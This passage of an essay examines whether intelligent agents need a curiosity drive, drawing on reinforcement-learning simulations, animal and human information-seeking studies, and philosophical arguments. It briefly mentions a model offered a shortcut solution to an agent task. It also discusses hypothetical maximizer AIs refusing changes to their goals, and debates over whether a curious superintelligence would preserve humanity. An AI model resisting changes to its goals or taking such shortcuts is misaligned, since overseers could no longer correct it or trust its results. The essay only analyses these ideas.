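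A real system could combine these mechanisms, and adding a curiosity term to the reward wouldn't settle the question, since that could also produce a habit. In Rentschler and Roberts's lever task, the blocks ended at random, so the agent never knew which pull was its last. Its choices therefore can't show whether it would have stopped exploring if it had known. The agent trained without credit for later episodes is easier to classify, because it had no reason to forecast the later benefits of exploring. If Rentschler and Roberts are right about the cause, it explored because its predictions were noisy in a useful way.

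Engländer and colleagues' agents also seem to act more from habit than from calculation. They ran the usual commands for looking around, read the results, and went on as if they had seen nothing unusual. One command offered gpt-oss-120b the complete solution to its AppWorld task. If the model had been choosing actions by predicting which would best help it finish the task, and had no objection to using the solution, it would have run that command.

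## Why are humans curious, and does their curiosity follow reward?

Animals were learning useful things long before anyone could calculate the value of information, so they are evidence that a curiosity drive works. A common reply is that curiosity is only a response to reward. This can mean that natural selection favoured curious ancestors because they left more descendants, or that a person's curiosity rises and falls with what they stand to gain from an answer. One claim could be true without the other. People probably like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a sweet drink can taste just as good to someone who knows it has no calories.

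### Why selection might favour curiosity

If selection favours only reproduction, an animal that enjoyed only having descendants would seem to do better than one that also enjoyed finding things out. Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this idea with simulated learners in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They imagined a designer who chooses what a learner finds rewarding and cares only about the learner's fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success. The learner tries to get as much reward as it can and has no information about fitness. The designer tries many possible rewards over many simulated lifetimes and keeps the one that produces the highest average fitness.

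In one simulation, the learner is a bird in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, but the bird can't see it until they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. Its reward at each step is

R = β₁ × E + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

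Here E is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards novelty, giving 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. The designer chooses the weights β₁ and β₂.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
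|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got about one worm in its whole life, far fewer than a bird that wandered at random. It planned its moves by predicting their results, so it was a consequentialist agent, but its model of the world was bad. It assumed that only what it could perceive at the moment mattered. Once it had eaten a worm somewhere, it expected to find food there again, and it had no way to represent that it had just checked a corridor and found nothing.

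The best bird had the same faulty model, but the novelty reward kept it moving, and it searched the corridors systematically. It also needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have eaten worms only by accident.

Rewarding eating alone was one of the candidates, so the best reward had to do at least as well. More interesting are how much better it did and that it gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. But Singh and colleagues included the novelty term because they expected it to help this bird. The simulation shows that a designer who cares only about how many worms the bird eats can have good reason to reward something else, but not how easily natural selection would arrive at such a reward.

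Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic rewards and ordinary ones. Even sex is only a step towards having descendants, though a more direct one than play, and an animal can enjoy either without any thought of reproduction.

### Why the advantage shrinks

A drive helps this bird because the bird's abilities are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied those limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In their first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. The farthest worm took eight steps to reach and eat. A bird that could plan three steps ahead, with a worm six steps away, expected no food from any action and so chose at random. With a reward for novelty, it moved around systematically until a worm came within its planning range.

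The novelty reward helped most when the bird could plan a few steps ahead. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, since that bird acted at random whatever the reward. Nor did it help once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, because a bird rewarded only for eating then behaved optimally.

Sorg and colleagues then hid the worm again and ran the simulation for 200,000 steps. The bird rewarded only for eating got less than 0.1 worms per 10,000 steps, while the bird with the best mixture of rewards got about 745. But a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal, and planned accordingly, got about 1,153. It went to unchecked corridors because the worm might be there, so it didn't need a reward for novelty.

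The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, the best desire evolution could give them would be to have as many descendants as possible. A separate desire for food or sex would only make them worse at achieving it. Because people lack that understanding, they benefit from wanting the intermediate steps too.

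Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of special rewards generally disappears as an agent's limits are removed, though their experiments support this only in very small worlds. The conjecture implies that the value of a drive depends on what a machine can't already do by planning and remembering. Since every real agent has limits, a drive could still be useful even to a very capable machine.

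A drive can also be too strong. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, an agent has to open boxes to get food. Some of the rewards they tried made the agent keep the boxes open more often than the best reward did, but it got less food because it didn't stop to eat.

### Built in or learned?

Selection could have favoured curious behaviour without building in a drive to explore. A young animal might explore at first by accident, find food, and come to like exploring because it led to food. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation, very influential in the mid-twentieth century, explained behaviour this way. It traced all motives to basic needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and avoiding pain, or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them.

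Singh and colleagues summarise why most psychologists came to reject this account of exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. A learned reward, such as a sound that used to come before food, loses its appeal if the food stops coming, but the chance to explore stays appealing without any food. Under certain conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys working for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward.

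These animals went to some trouble for new experiences, but the experiments don't show that they learned anything useful. An experiment by Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik, published in 1930, tested whether rats learn a maze without reward. They put hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11. The third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had always had food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary. One rewarded trial is too few to explain such a large improvement, so the rats must have learned a lot about the maze during the first ten days, although they had done little to show it.

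Psychologists call this latent learning. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* presents the experiment as the origin of the distinction between what an animal has learned and what it does. The experiment matters here because the rats acquired knowledge before it was useful, and used it as soon as it became useful.

But the rats didn't choose to enter the maze, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about seeking knowledge. A rat could learn the layout just by being there, without wanting to know it. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* points out that the group that never had food also got slightly better at finding its way. Perhaps leaving the maze at the end was a small reward.

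The simulation with the boxes shows how a drive could produce the same pattern. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward function for this version subtracted 0.05 on most steps when the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so the agent kept opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it knew how to reach the boxes and open them, and could start eating straight away. The reward function only encouraged the agent to play with boxes. The agent had to learn how to open them and where they were, since they were in different corners in different lifetimes.

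### Information for its own sake

To test whether an animal wants information for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer it information it can't use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, did this with two macaque monkeys. On each trial the monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it and, a few seconds later, got either a large or a small drink of water. The two amounts were equally likely whichever target it chose. One target was followed by a symbol that showed how much water was coming, and the other by a random symbol.

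One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other almost every time. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested whether the monkeys were using the warning to prepare their mouths and so enjoy the water more. They changed the task so that an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys could choose only whether to see one even earlier as well. Both monkeys still preferred to know sooner. When the colours swapped meanings, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

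The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons, which are important in learning from reward. Dopamine neurons typically fire a burst when something turns out better than the animal expected, and briefly go quiet when it turns out worse. Many of the neurons that responded this way to news about water also became more active when the informative target appeared, and less active when only the random one was available. The monkey that preferred information more strongly also had the stronger neural response to it.

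For these monkeys, information seems to have been one of the rewards. It didn't bring them more water, and they didn't need to expect that it would. So it can be misleading to describe what happens in the brain as "curiosity responds to reward".

People will pay for the same kind of information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues gave 40 people a series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents. Before each result, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants could choose a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss, or a set unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted from any winnings. Participants knew that their choice couldn't affect the result.

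Since the cards couldn't change any decision, someone who cared only about money would never pay for them. At a price of 5 cents, choosing the informative cards reduced the expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5. Participants still chose the informative set in about 44% of trials, and gave up an average of 2.9% of the money available. They chose it less often as the price rose, but some still chose it at 5 cents.

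Bennett and colleagues compared two explanations of these choices. In one, people value information only for the money it can bring. In the other, they also dislike staying uncertain, and some dislike it more than others. The second explanation fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. The preference also stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so people weren't just trying the informative cards until they learned the cards were useless.

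### Other reasons to want to know

An animal can prefer early news without wanting to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a symbol that signals a large drink gives a monkey 3 units of pleasure, and one that signals a small drink gives it 1 unit of displeasure. If the two are equally likely, seeing a symbol is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. The monkey would choose the informative target for the good news, even though it would rather not see the bad news. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their experiment doesn't rule out this possibility.

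Some evidence from brain imaging also suggests that people enjoy looking forward to things. *The value of what's to come* reports that activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked the value of anticipating a reward, separately from the expected value of the reward itself. Early news of a win would give someone longer to enjoy the prospect.

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the animal experiments and reports mixed results. Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all choose advance information that can't get them more food, but goldfish did not in the one study of them. Pigeons don't seem interested in signals that only make bad outcomes clear, which suggests they want good news. Rats, however, prefer to be informed even when no conspicuous signal announces the good outcome. Ajuwon and colleagues think the best evidence of humanlike curiosity in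 animals comes mainly from rhesus macaques.

Pigeons and starlings will choose the informative option even when it is five times less profitable. One explanation is that they follow a foraging rule that works well in the wild. Suppose a starling can search two kinds of place, each taking 10 seconds. The first has food 20% of the time, and a sign at the start shows whether it does. The second has food 50% of the time but has no sign.

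1. In the wild, the starling can leave the first kind of place as soon as it sees a bad sign. It spends an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 seconds on each visit and gets 0.2 items of food, or one item every 10 seconds.
2. The second kind of place gives it half an item every 10 seconds, or one every 20 seconds.
3. In the laboratory, the starling has to wait the full 10 seconds whatever the sign shows, so the first option gives only one item every 50 seconds.

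If travel takes no time, the starling should prefer places with signs in the wild and places without them in the laboratory. A starling that always preferred signs would do well until it was caged. On this account, the starling prefers signs because that preference brought its ancestors more food, not because it seeks knowledge for its own sake. The experiment has removed the conditions that made the preference useful.

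Ajuwon and colleagues note that the original version of this theory couldn't explain why rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, stop choosing the information when it means giving up a lot of reward. More than one of the explanations could also be true, since an animal might both like good news and dislike uncertainty.

All of this work also concerns a narrow kind of curiosity, the desire for news that arrives seconds before the outcome. A biologist who studies a worm for thirty years is curious about something other than her next reward. The experiments show that animals and people can want useless information, but we learn much less from them about why a person takes up one subject and ignores another.

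### The information gap

The economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. People find it unpleasant to have a question in mind and not know the answer, and they want the answer even if it would be no use. *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2014) places this motive among three others.

| | Connected to a decision | Not connected to a decision |
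|---|---|---|
| What the answer might be | Wanting to make a better choice | Wanting to think about pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones |
| Having an answer at all | Being put off or attracted by a choice because a fact is missing | Curiosity |

The top left cell contains the ordinary value of information. The bottom left is for facts that bear on a decision but that nobody can obtain. In one study that Golman and Loewenstein describe, such a missing fact bothered people who were considering whether to vaccinate a child. The vaccine carried a small risk, and they were more reluctant to use it if some children were highly vulnerable and others completely safe, with no way to tell which, than if every child faced a similar risk.

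The top right cell needs explaining, because it isn't obvious why anyone would expect news to make them feel worse on average. Suppose a professor is deciding whether to look at her teaching ratings. Thinking about good ratings gives her 5 units of pleasure, thinking about bad ones gives her 5 units of displeasure, and she believes there is an 80% chance that they are bad. Her present belief is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. Learning the ratings won't by itself change this average, because she has already allowed for both possibilities. But if looking makes her think about the ratings twice as much, the average becomes −6. She will avoid looking unless her curiosity or the usefulness of the ratings outweighs the extra 3 units of displeasure. If she had thought there was an 80% chance of good ratings, looking would have raised the average from 3 to 6, and she would have had a reason to look.

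Golman and Loewenstein model people as maximising expected utility over both states of mind and material outcomes. In that model, a curious person is a consequentialist agent with a terminal value for having answers, like the beetle-counter. Real human curiosity may not work like this, because a person who turns to look at something odd hasn't necessarily predicted how they will feel afterwards.

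The information-gap account also implies that curiosity has a limit. If curiosity is a desire to answer a question that people already have in mind, it gives them no direct reason to look into a possibility they are unaware of. In this respect they are like the machine that did not know catalysts existed.

People who like novelty may be better off indirectly, because they will wander into places where new questions come up. Golman and Loewenstein point out that someone who picks up a detective story expects it to raise a question without knowing which one. But a machine that puts a value on unforeseen discoveries could go to the same places.

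### Does it follow usefulness, or payment?

Curiosity can grow when people learn that a subject is useful. In *If it's important, then I am curious*, Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo asked 240 people to rate their curiosity about the biology of fruit flies and of rats from 1 to 7. Each participant then read an article about each animal. One article described how much research on its animal could benefit medicine, and the other questioned whether research on its animal would benefit medicine at all. Curiosity rose by 1.04 points after the article describing the benefits and by 0.44 after the one questioning them.

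The participants then chose five more facts to read from a set of eight, four about each animal. They saw only labels such as "Rat Fact 3201", so they couldn't choose the facts that sounded entertaining. On average, they picked three about the animal described to them as useful and two about the other.

The favourable articles also made people feel that they understood the subject better, which might have made them more curious about it however useful it was. When Dubey and colleagues controlled for this, the difference between the two kinds of article fell from 0.60 points to 0.42. When they controlled for how useful people thought the knowledge would be, it fell to 0.26. So perceived usefulness seems to explain a good part of the effect, but not all.

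Their second experiment, with 203 people, compared three articles about fruit flies. One contained interesting facts about reproduction, one explained how the flies help the environment, and one explained their value to medical research. Understanding increased by similar amounts in all three groups, but curiosity increased most among those who read about medicine. These readers also found their article more surprising than readers of the environmental article did, so surprise may explain some of the difference.

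This is the best evidence here that a living person's curiosity follows what they stand to gain. It fits Carruthers's view of curiosity as a diluted form of practical inquiry better than it fits a strict division between curiosity and practical inquiry. But the participants only rated their interest and chose what to read in a short online study, so it doesn't show that usefulness keeps people interested for years. And even the article that questioned the value of the research made people a little more curious than before.

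Paying people to do something can make them less inclined to do it once the pay stops. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci reported an experiment in which students worked on a puzzle in three sessions. He paid one group for each solution in the second session only. In the third, he left the students alone for a few minutes with the puzzle and some magazines. Those whose pay had stopped spent less time on the puzzle than they had in the first session, unlike those who had never been paid.

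Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found something similar in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. The surprise certificate had no such effect, so the reward alone didn't cause the drop. Lepper and his colleagues thought that the children who had been promised a certificate had come to see drawing as a way to get a prize.

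Psychologists have argued ever since about how general this effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of about 100 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce interest. They found a small harmful effect only when people expected a tangible reward and got it just for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that the earlier analysis had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks, while praise tended to increase it.

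Both sides accept that a reward can reduce interest under some conditions, so curiosity isn't simply the sum of everything a person expects to get. This needn't conflict with the fruit-fly experiments. Telling someone that fruit flies matter to medicine gives them a reason to want the answer, while paying them to read about fruit flies gives them a reason to keep reading until the payments stop. The payment experiments involved drawing and solving puzzles, which aren't quite the same as wanting to know something, so they are only indirect evidence about curiosity.

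### What the human case supports

Curiosity leads people to knowledge whose use nobody has foreseen. A person with a drive to learn doesn't need to work out what the knowledge is for. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that the drive is useful in large part because it leads an animal to learn about its surroundings when calculating the later benefit would be impossible.

Human history doesn't show that an agent needs a curiosity drive to discover what people have discovered. Showing that would require a comparison with agents that lacked the drive but were otherwise at least as capable, and history doesn't contain any. Curious people also plan, read each other's work and get paid, so it is hard to tell how much of what they discovered was due to curiosity alone.

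The fact that so many animals have the drive isn't strong evidence either. Evolution can make a rat enjoy new places much more easily than it can make the rat estimate well what they are worth, so drives might be common because they evolve easily, even if a good calculation would work better. As a small example, the bird that remembered which corridors it had checked did better than the bird with the novelty reward, but it needed a better memory.

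That example is limited too, because the remembering bird knew that it was looking for a worm and that the worm was at the end of a corridor. Nobody has run the same comparison in a world where the learner doesn't know what might be worth finding, which is where a drive should be most likely to help.

### Where curiosity goes wrong

Curiosity also leads people away from useful knowledge. Golman and Loewenstein note that a puzzle someone can't solve can torment them and keep them searching. How curious people feel depends on things like how noticeable and surprising the question is, which don't reliably indicate whether an answer exists or would help. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the same desire for certainty might contribute to compulsive checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder and to hospitals ordering uninformative laboratory tests.

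People also avoid useful information. According to Golman and Loewenstein, many decline medical tests even when the tests are free, require only ticking a box while giving blood, and could affect their treatment. An agent that cared only about its health, and trusted itself to respond sensibly, would take the test. Curiosity gives people a motive to take it too, but their wish not to think about bad news can be stronger.

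People can find useful explanations dull, as with the mathematics of lightning that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that telling students what the mathematics is good for might make them more curious about it. But someone has to know its use first, so this can't correct curiosity when nobody yet knows what the knowledge is for, which is exactly when the curiosity drive was supposed to have the advantage.

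When people do know how knowledge will be useful, they can overrule their curiosity, as Byrnes did with his boring books. Similarly, a person who studies tax law to avoid a fine learns something they wouldn't have learned out of curiosity, because they expect it to be useful.

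## Would an agent give itself a curiosity drive, or keep one it had?

People can temporarily overrule their curiosity, but they can't remove it or choose what interests them. A machine that understood its own code might be able to do both. Whether it would want to depends on its current goals, because it would use those to judge the change.

### The pill

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone tells it how much pleasure people get from finding things out, and suggests that it redesign itself to feel the same. The AI can accurately predict that it would be happy, would never want to change back, and would use some resources for happiness instead of cubes. If it expects to make 1,000 cubes as it is and 950 after the change, it rejects the suggestion. The happiness doesn't affect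 the comparison, because the AI doesn't currently value happiness.

Yudkowsky and Soares then reverse the example. If you took a pill that made you care about titanium cubes above everything else, your future self would beg not to be changed back, but that doesn't give you a reason to take the pill.

Curiosity is useful, but that alone doesn't give an agent a reason to make it pleasurable. Opening the car door is useful on a trip to buy groceries, yet it would be strange to want a drug that made it delightful. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and an addict might keep opening and closing the door without ever getting in. Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have no special reason to tie the feeling to discoveries, since it could make itself feel good all the time.

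The argument assumes that the machine already allows for unforeseen discoveries when it values information. A curiosity drive could then help the machine's goals only by changing what it investigates, and those changes would sometimes lead it away from the option with the best forecast. So a machine that trusts its forecasts has no reason to want the drive.

This argument is convincing for a machine whose estimates are accurate and effortless. But the value of an unforeseen discovery is harder to estimate than the value of opening a car door. Such estimates are rough and can take a lot of work, so a machine that makes them poorly or slowly might do better by following a motive like curiosity than by calculating each time.

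### Motives that serve a goal

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton made a case for such motives in ethics. He was writing about people who want to do as much good as possible, but most of his reasoning applies to an agent with any goal.

He describes a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A coach advises him to think less about winning and more about the game. The player works at this until he enjoys tennis for its own sake, and he plays better. He hasn't deceived himself or given up wanting to win, and he would have dropped the plan if his game had got worse.

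Railton defines a "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone who is committed to living in the way that actually has the best results, but not to any particular method of making decisions. Such a person can do something for its own sake, or for a friend's sake, as long as they would live differently if they found that living this way didn't lead to the best results.

Railton gives several reasons why calculating each time can have worse results. In an emergency there may be no time for it. Someone who tries to work out how long to deliberate must first decide how long to spend on that question, and so on without end. It is better to have a habit of giving more time to decisions that look important. Deliberating can also keep someone from acting, as with a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he stops to consider whether to ask for a raise.

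He accepts that a good disposition will sometimes produce a bad action. Someone who always helps quickly in emergencies will occasionally make a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented. The disposition can still be worth having if the person would do worse without it and can't develop one that works only in the right cases.

The same reasoning can apply to inquiry. Suppose the paperclip maximizer comes across 1,000 odd objects. Inspecting one uses 1 unit of resources, and 50 of them each hold something worth 30 units. It can inspect them all, as a very curious creature might, or first estimate which are worth inspecting.

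| Method | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Inspect everything | 500 |
| Estimate perfectly, at no cost | 1,450 |
| Estimate perfectly, using 1.2 units per object | 250 |
| Estimate at no cost, but miss 20 of the 50 | 870 |
| Estimate using 0.5 units per object, and miss 20 of the 50 | 370 |

Perfect estimates save the machine 950 useless inspections, so they are worth making only if they use less than 0.95 units per object. If estimates used no units but were biased, inspecting everything would be better only if the bias made the machine miss at least 33 of the 50 valuable objects. Moderate bias is enough if the estimates also use a moderate number of units, as the last row shows.

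However, the machine could follow the rule "inspect everything odd" without enjoying anything or wanting knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares already allow for such policies. To show that the machine should give itself a curiosity drive, one would have to show that the drive works better than the rule.

An agent might give itself a curiosity drive, or keep one, to help it persist with long inquiries. Suppose an inquiry takes two years and produces nothing useful until the end, and the agent reconsiders it at the start of each month. If each new estimate has an independent 10% chance of being wrong enough to make the agent quit, it has only about an 8% chance of finishing. A strong interest in the subject could keep it working despite the bad estimates. But the agent could also decide to reconsider only at the start of each year, which would raise its chance of finishing to 81%.

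The tennis player needed more than a rule because a person who cares only about winning finds it hard not to think about winning. A machine might have a similar problem if its goals kept interrupting its work, but a consequentialist agent need not have this problem.

Railton's friendship example is stronger than his tennis example, but harder to extend to inquiry. Someone who wants the happiness that friendship brings has to become a loyal friend, because merely seeming loyal doesn't bring the same happiness. The motive is part of what makes the friendship valuable. But a fact about beetles is equally useful for making paperclips whether the machine learned it out of fascination or by following a rule.

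Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's solution doesn't work even for friendship. Whatever the consequentialist's motives, the friendship would still end if it stopped serving the general good, and a friend might reasonably be hurt to learn this. For inquiry, such a condition is an advantage, because a maximizer would want any curiosity it gave itself to stop when it no longer led to more paperclips.

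An interest that is conditional in this way can still be genuine. Railton distinguishes how strong a commitment is from how it is structured. Someone values a thing for its own sake if it gives them reasons that don't depend on their other concerns, even if those reasons can be outweighed. So the maximizer could choose to become curious in the narrow sense, though it would then no longer be purely consequentialist.

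A machine will give itself a curiosity drive, or keep one, only if it expects to benefit, so some of the machines that a drive would help most won't choose one. The agent with a dogmatic prior expects terrible punishment if it explores, so it would also expect a drive to explore to be disastrous. Railton suggests a method that might help in less extreme cases. A person who wants to be happy can look at which people like them seem happiest and try to develop the same traits. Similarly, a maximizer that noticed curious machines making more paperclips could copy their curiosity without knowing what was wrong with its own estimates. It might do better to find out what those machines had discovered and correct its estimates.

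### Replacing a drive

Evolution or training might give many agents a curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with one might well replace it with a calculation. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to use its resources efficiently, and a curiosity drive can waste them, for example on useless puzzle games. They make an exception for AIs that prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

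If the drive is only a mechanism for finding useful things, an agent can clearly benefit from replacing it. The simulated bird that remembered which corridors it had checked found more worms than the bird with the novelty reward. But the new mechanism has to be enough of an improvement to justify the work of installing it and the risk of a mistake. An agent unsure of its estimates has good reason to keep the drive running while it tests the replacement.

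If the agent wants knowledge for its own sake, a change that made it stop wanting knowledge would be like the pill. Railton counts knowledge as an intrinsic good, along with happiness, beauty and others, and points out that learning something can contribute to the good in itself as well as through its later effects. Suppose a machine values a unit of knowledge as much as a unit of paperclips. It expects 900 units of paperclips and 200 of knowledge if it keeps its curiosity, and 1,000 and 50 if it doesn't. It should keep its curiosity, because the total is 1,100 with it and 1,050 without it. The machine's present goals count against the change, which is also why the cube maximizer refuses to become curious.

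The machine might still replace its feeling of curiosity while keeping knowledge as a goal. If using a calculation instead would bring it 950 units of paperclips and 300 of knowledge, it should switch, unless it also values the experience of wondering about things. Similarly, a person who loves history might accept a drug that made them study it more effectively, but refuse one that did this by making history feel tedious.

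It may not be obvious whether a machine's urge to look at odd things is a goal or only a means. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models could end up wanting some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that designers rewarded early on for exploring at random might also acquire its own instincts about information, probably unlike human curiosity. Such a machine would have to work out which kind of urge it had. The urge could influence the answer, since a machine that liked novelty might judge a replacement for that urge partly by how much novelty it would bring.

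### Boredom

People tend to lose interest in things they have already learned from, which leads them to explore. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom among the three most important human qualities, with sympathy and consciousness. He observes that boredom is selective, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with changing their mind in response to evidence, but people are supposed to get bored with playing the same video game level forever, even if the colours change slightly each time. Between these extremes, he thinks people want a steady supply of experiences that teach them something new.

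Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but Yudkowsky argues that they now value novelty for its own sake. Every agent has to balance exploration and exploitation, but he warns against inferring from this that every rational agent will get bored. He expects a paperclip maximizer to put a lot of resources into research at first, then less and less as the improvements get smaller. It would spend the rest of its time making paperclips by the best method it had found.

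A simple model shows how early this can happen. In each period, the machine either makes paperclips or does research. The first period of research raises its output per period by half of the original level, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. With 1,000 periods, it makes the most paperclips by spending eight on research and the other 992 on production, using the same method throughout. With a million periods, a thousand times as many, it should spend 18 on research, only ten more than before.

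Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that loves cheesecake and likewise stops trying new kinds once it has found the tastiest. They say it would know that a human would find the endless repetition boring, but it wouldn't care. They assume that its taste stays the same and that its goals include no penalty for repetition. Someone who valued novelty would want to try new cheesecakes even after learning that none would taste better.

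In a comment on the 2009 essay, Tim Tyler replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value. By boredom he meant a tendency not to keep searching the same part of the available options. He argued that any efficient agent has this tendency while most of the options are unexplored. A machine looking for a lost part in 100 bins, for instance, won't keep opening the same bin. The essay's maximizer, he argued, stops being bored only because it has no options left to explore.

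This is true of the bins but not of every search. The agent with two levers keeps pulling the new one because a single pull doesn't settle whether the lever is good. An efficient agent avoids looks that aren't worth the resources they use, but a repeated look can be worth it.

Tyler is also mistaken about why the maximizer stops. In the simple model, it stops because the next improvement would add less output than the maximizer would lose by doing the research, even though there are always more improvements to find. Exploration can therefore end with most of the search space unexplored. But if new conditions kept making the best method obsolete, the maximizer would keep going back to research, and it might look as restless as a person while that lasted.

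So Tyler and Yudkowsky largely agree about how an efficient agent behaves while it still has a lot to gain from exploring, and part of their dispute is over whether to call that behaviour boredom. They disagree more about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky later argued that the ideal balance between exploring and exploiting leads to a future that people would find boring and worthless. Tyler saw no good reason to believe this, and thought a civilisation should have roughly as much boredom as is useful to it. Facts about efficient exploration can't settle this disagreement, because someone who values novelty for its own sake wants more of it than is useful.

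Human boredom is probably partly instrumental, as Tyler says. He points out that boredom depends on the task, and that people mostly don't tire of food or sex. Yudkowsky wonders whether people get less easily bored as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. The first commenter under his essay doubts that most people want novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, since many seem happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Still, a person who wants a new experience when there is nothing to gain from it wants something the maximizer doesn't.

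### Keeping humans because they are interesting

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, hopes that a sufficiently curious AI would preserve humanity. According to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he reasons that people are more interesting than dust and asteroids, and so "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". Soares answers that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive, because the AI could use the same matter and energy for anything else it wanted to study. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI could build other minds that would interest it more, and that if it did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment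 Plan* (2023), compares people to fruit flies, which seldom benefit from scientists' curiosity about them. He also expects that studying simulations would take the AI fewer resources than studying living people, and that it would eventually learn what it wanted to know about human flourishing and move on.
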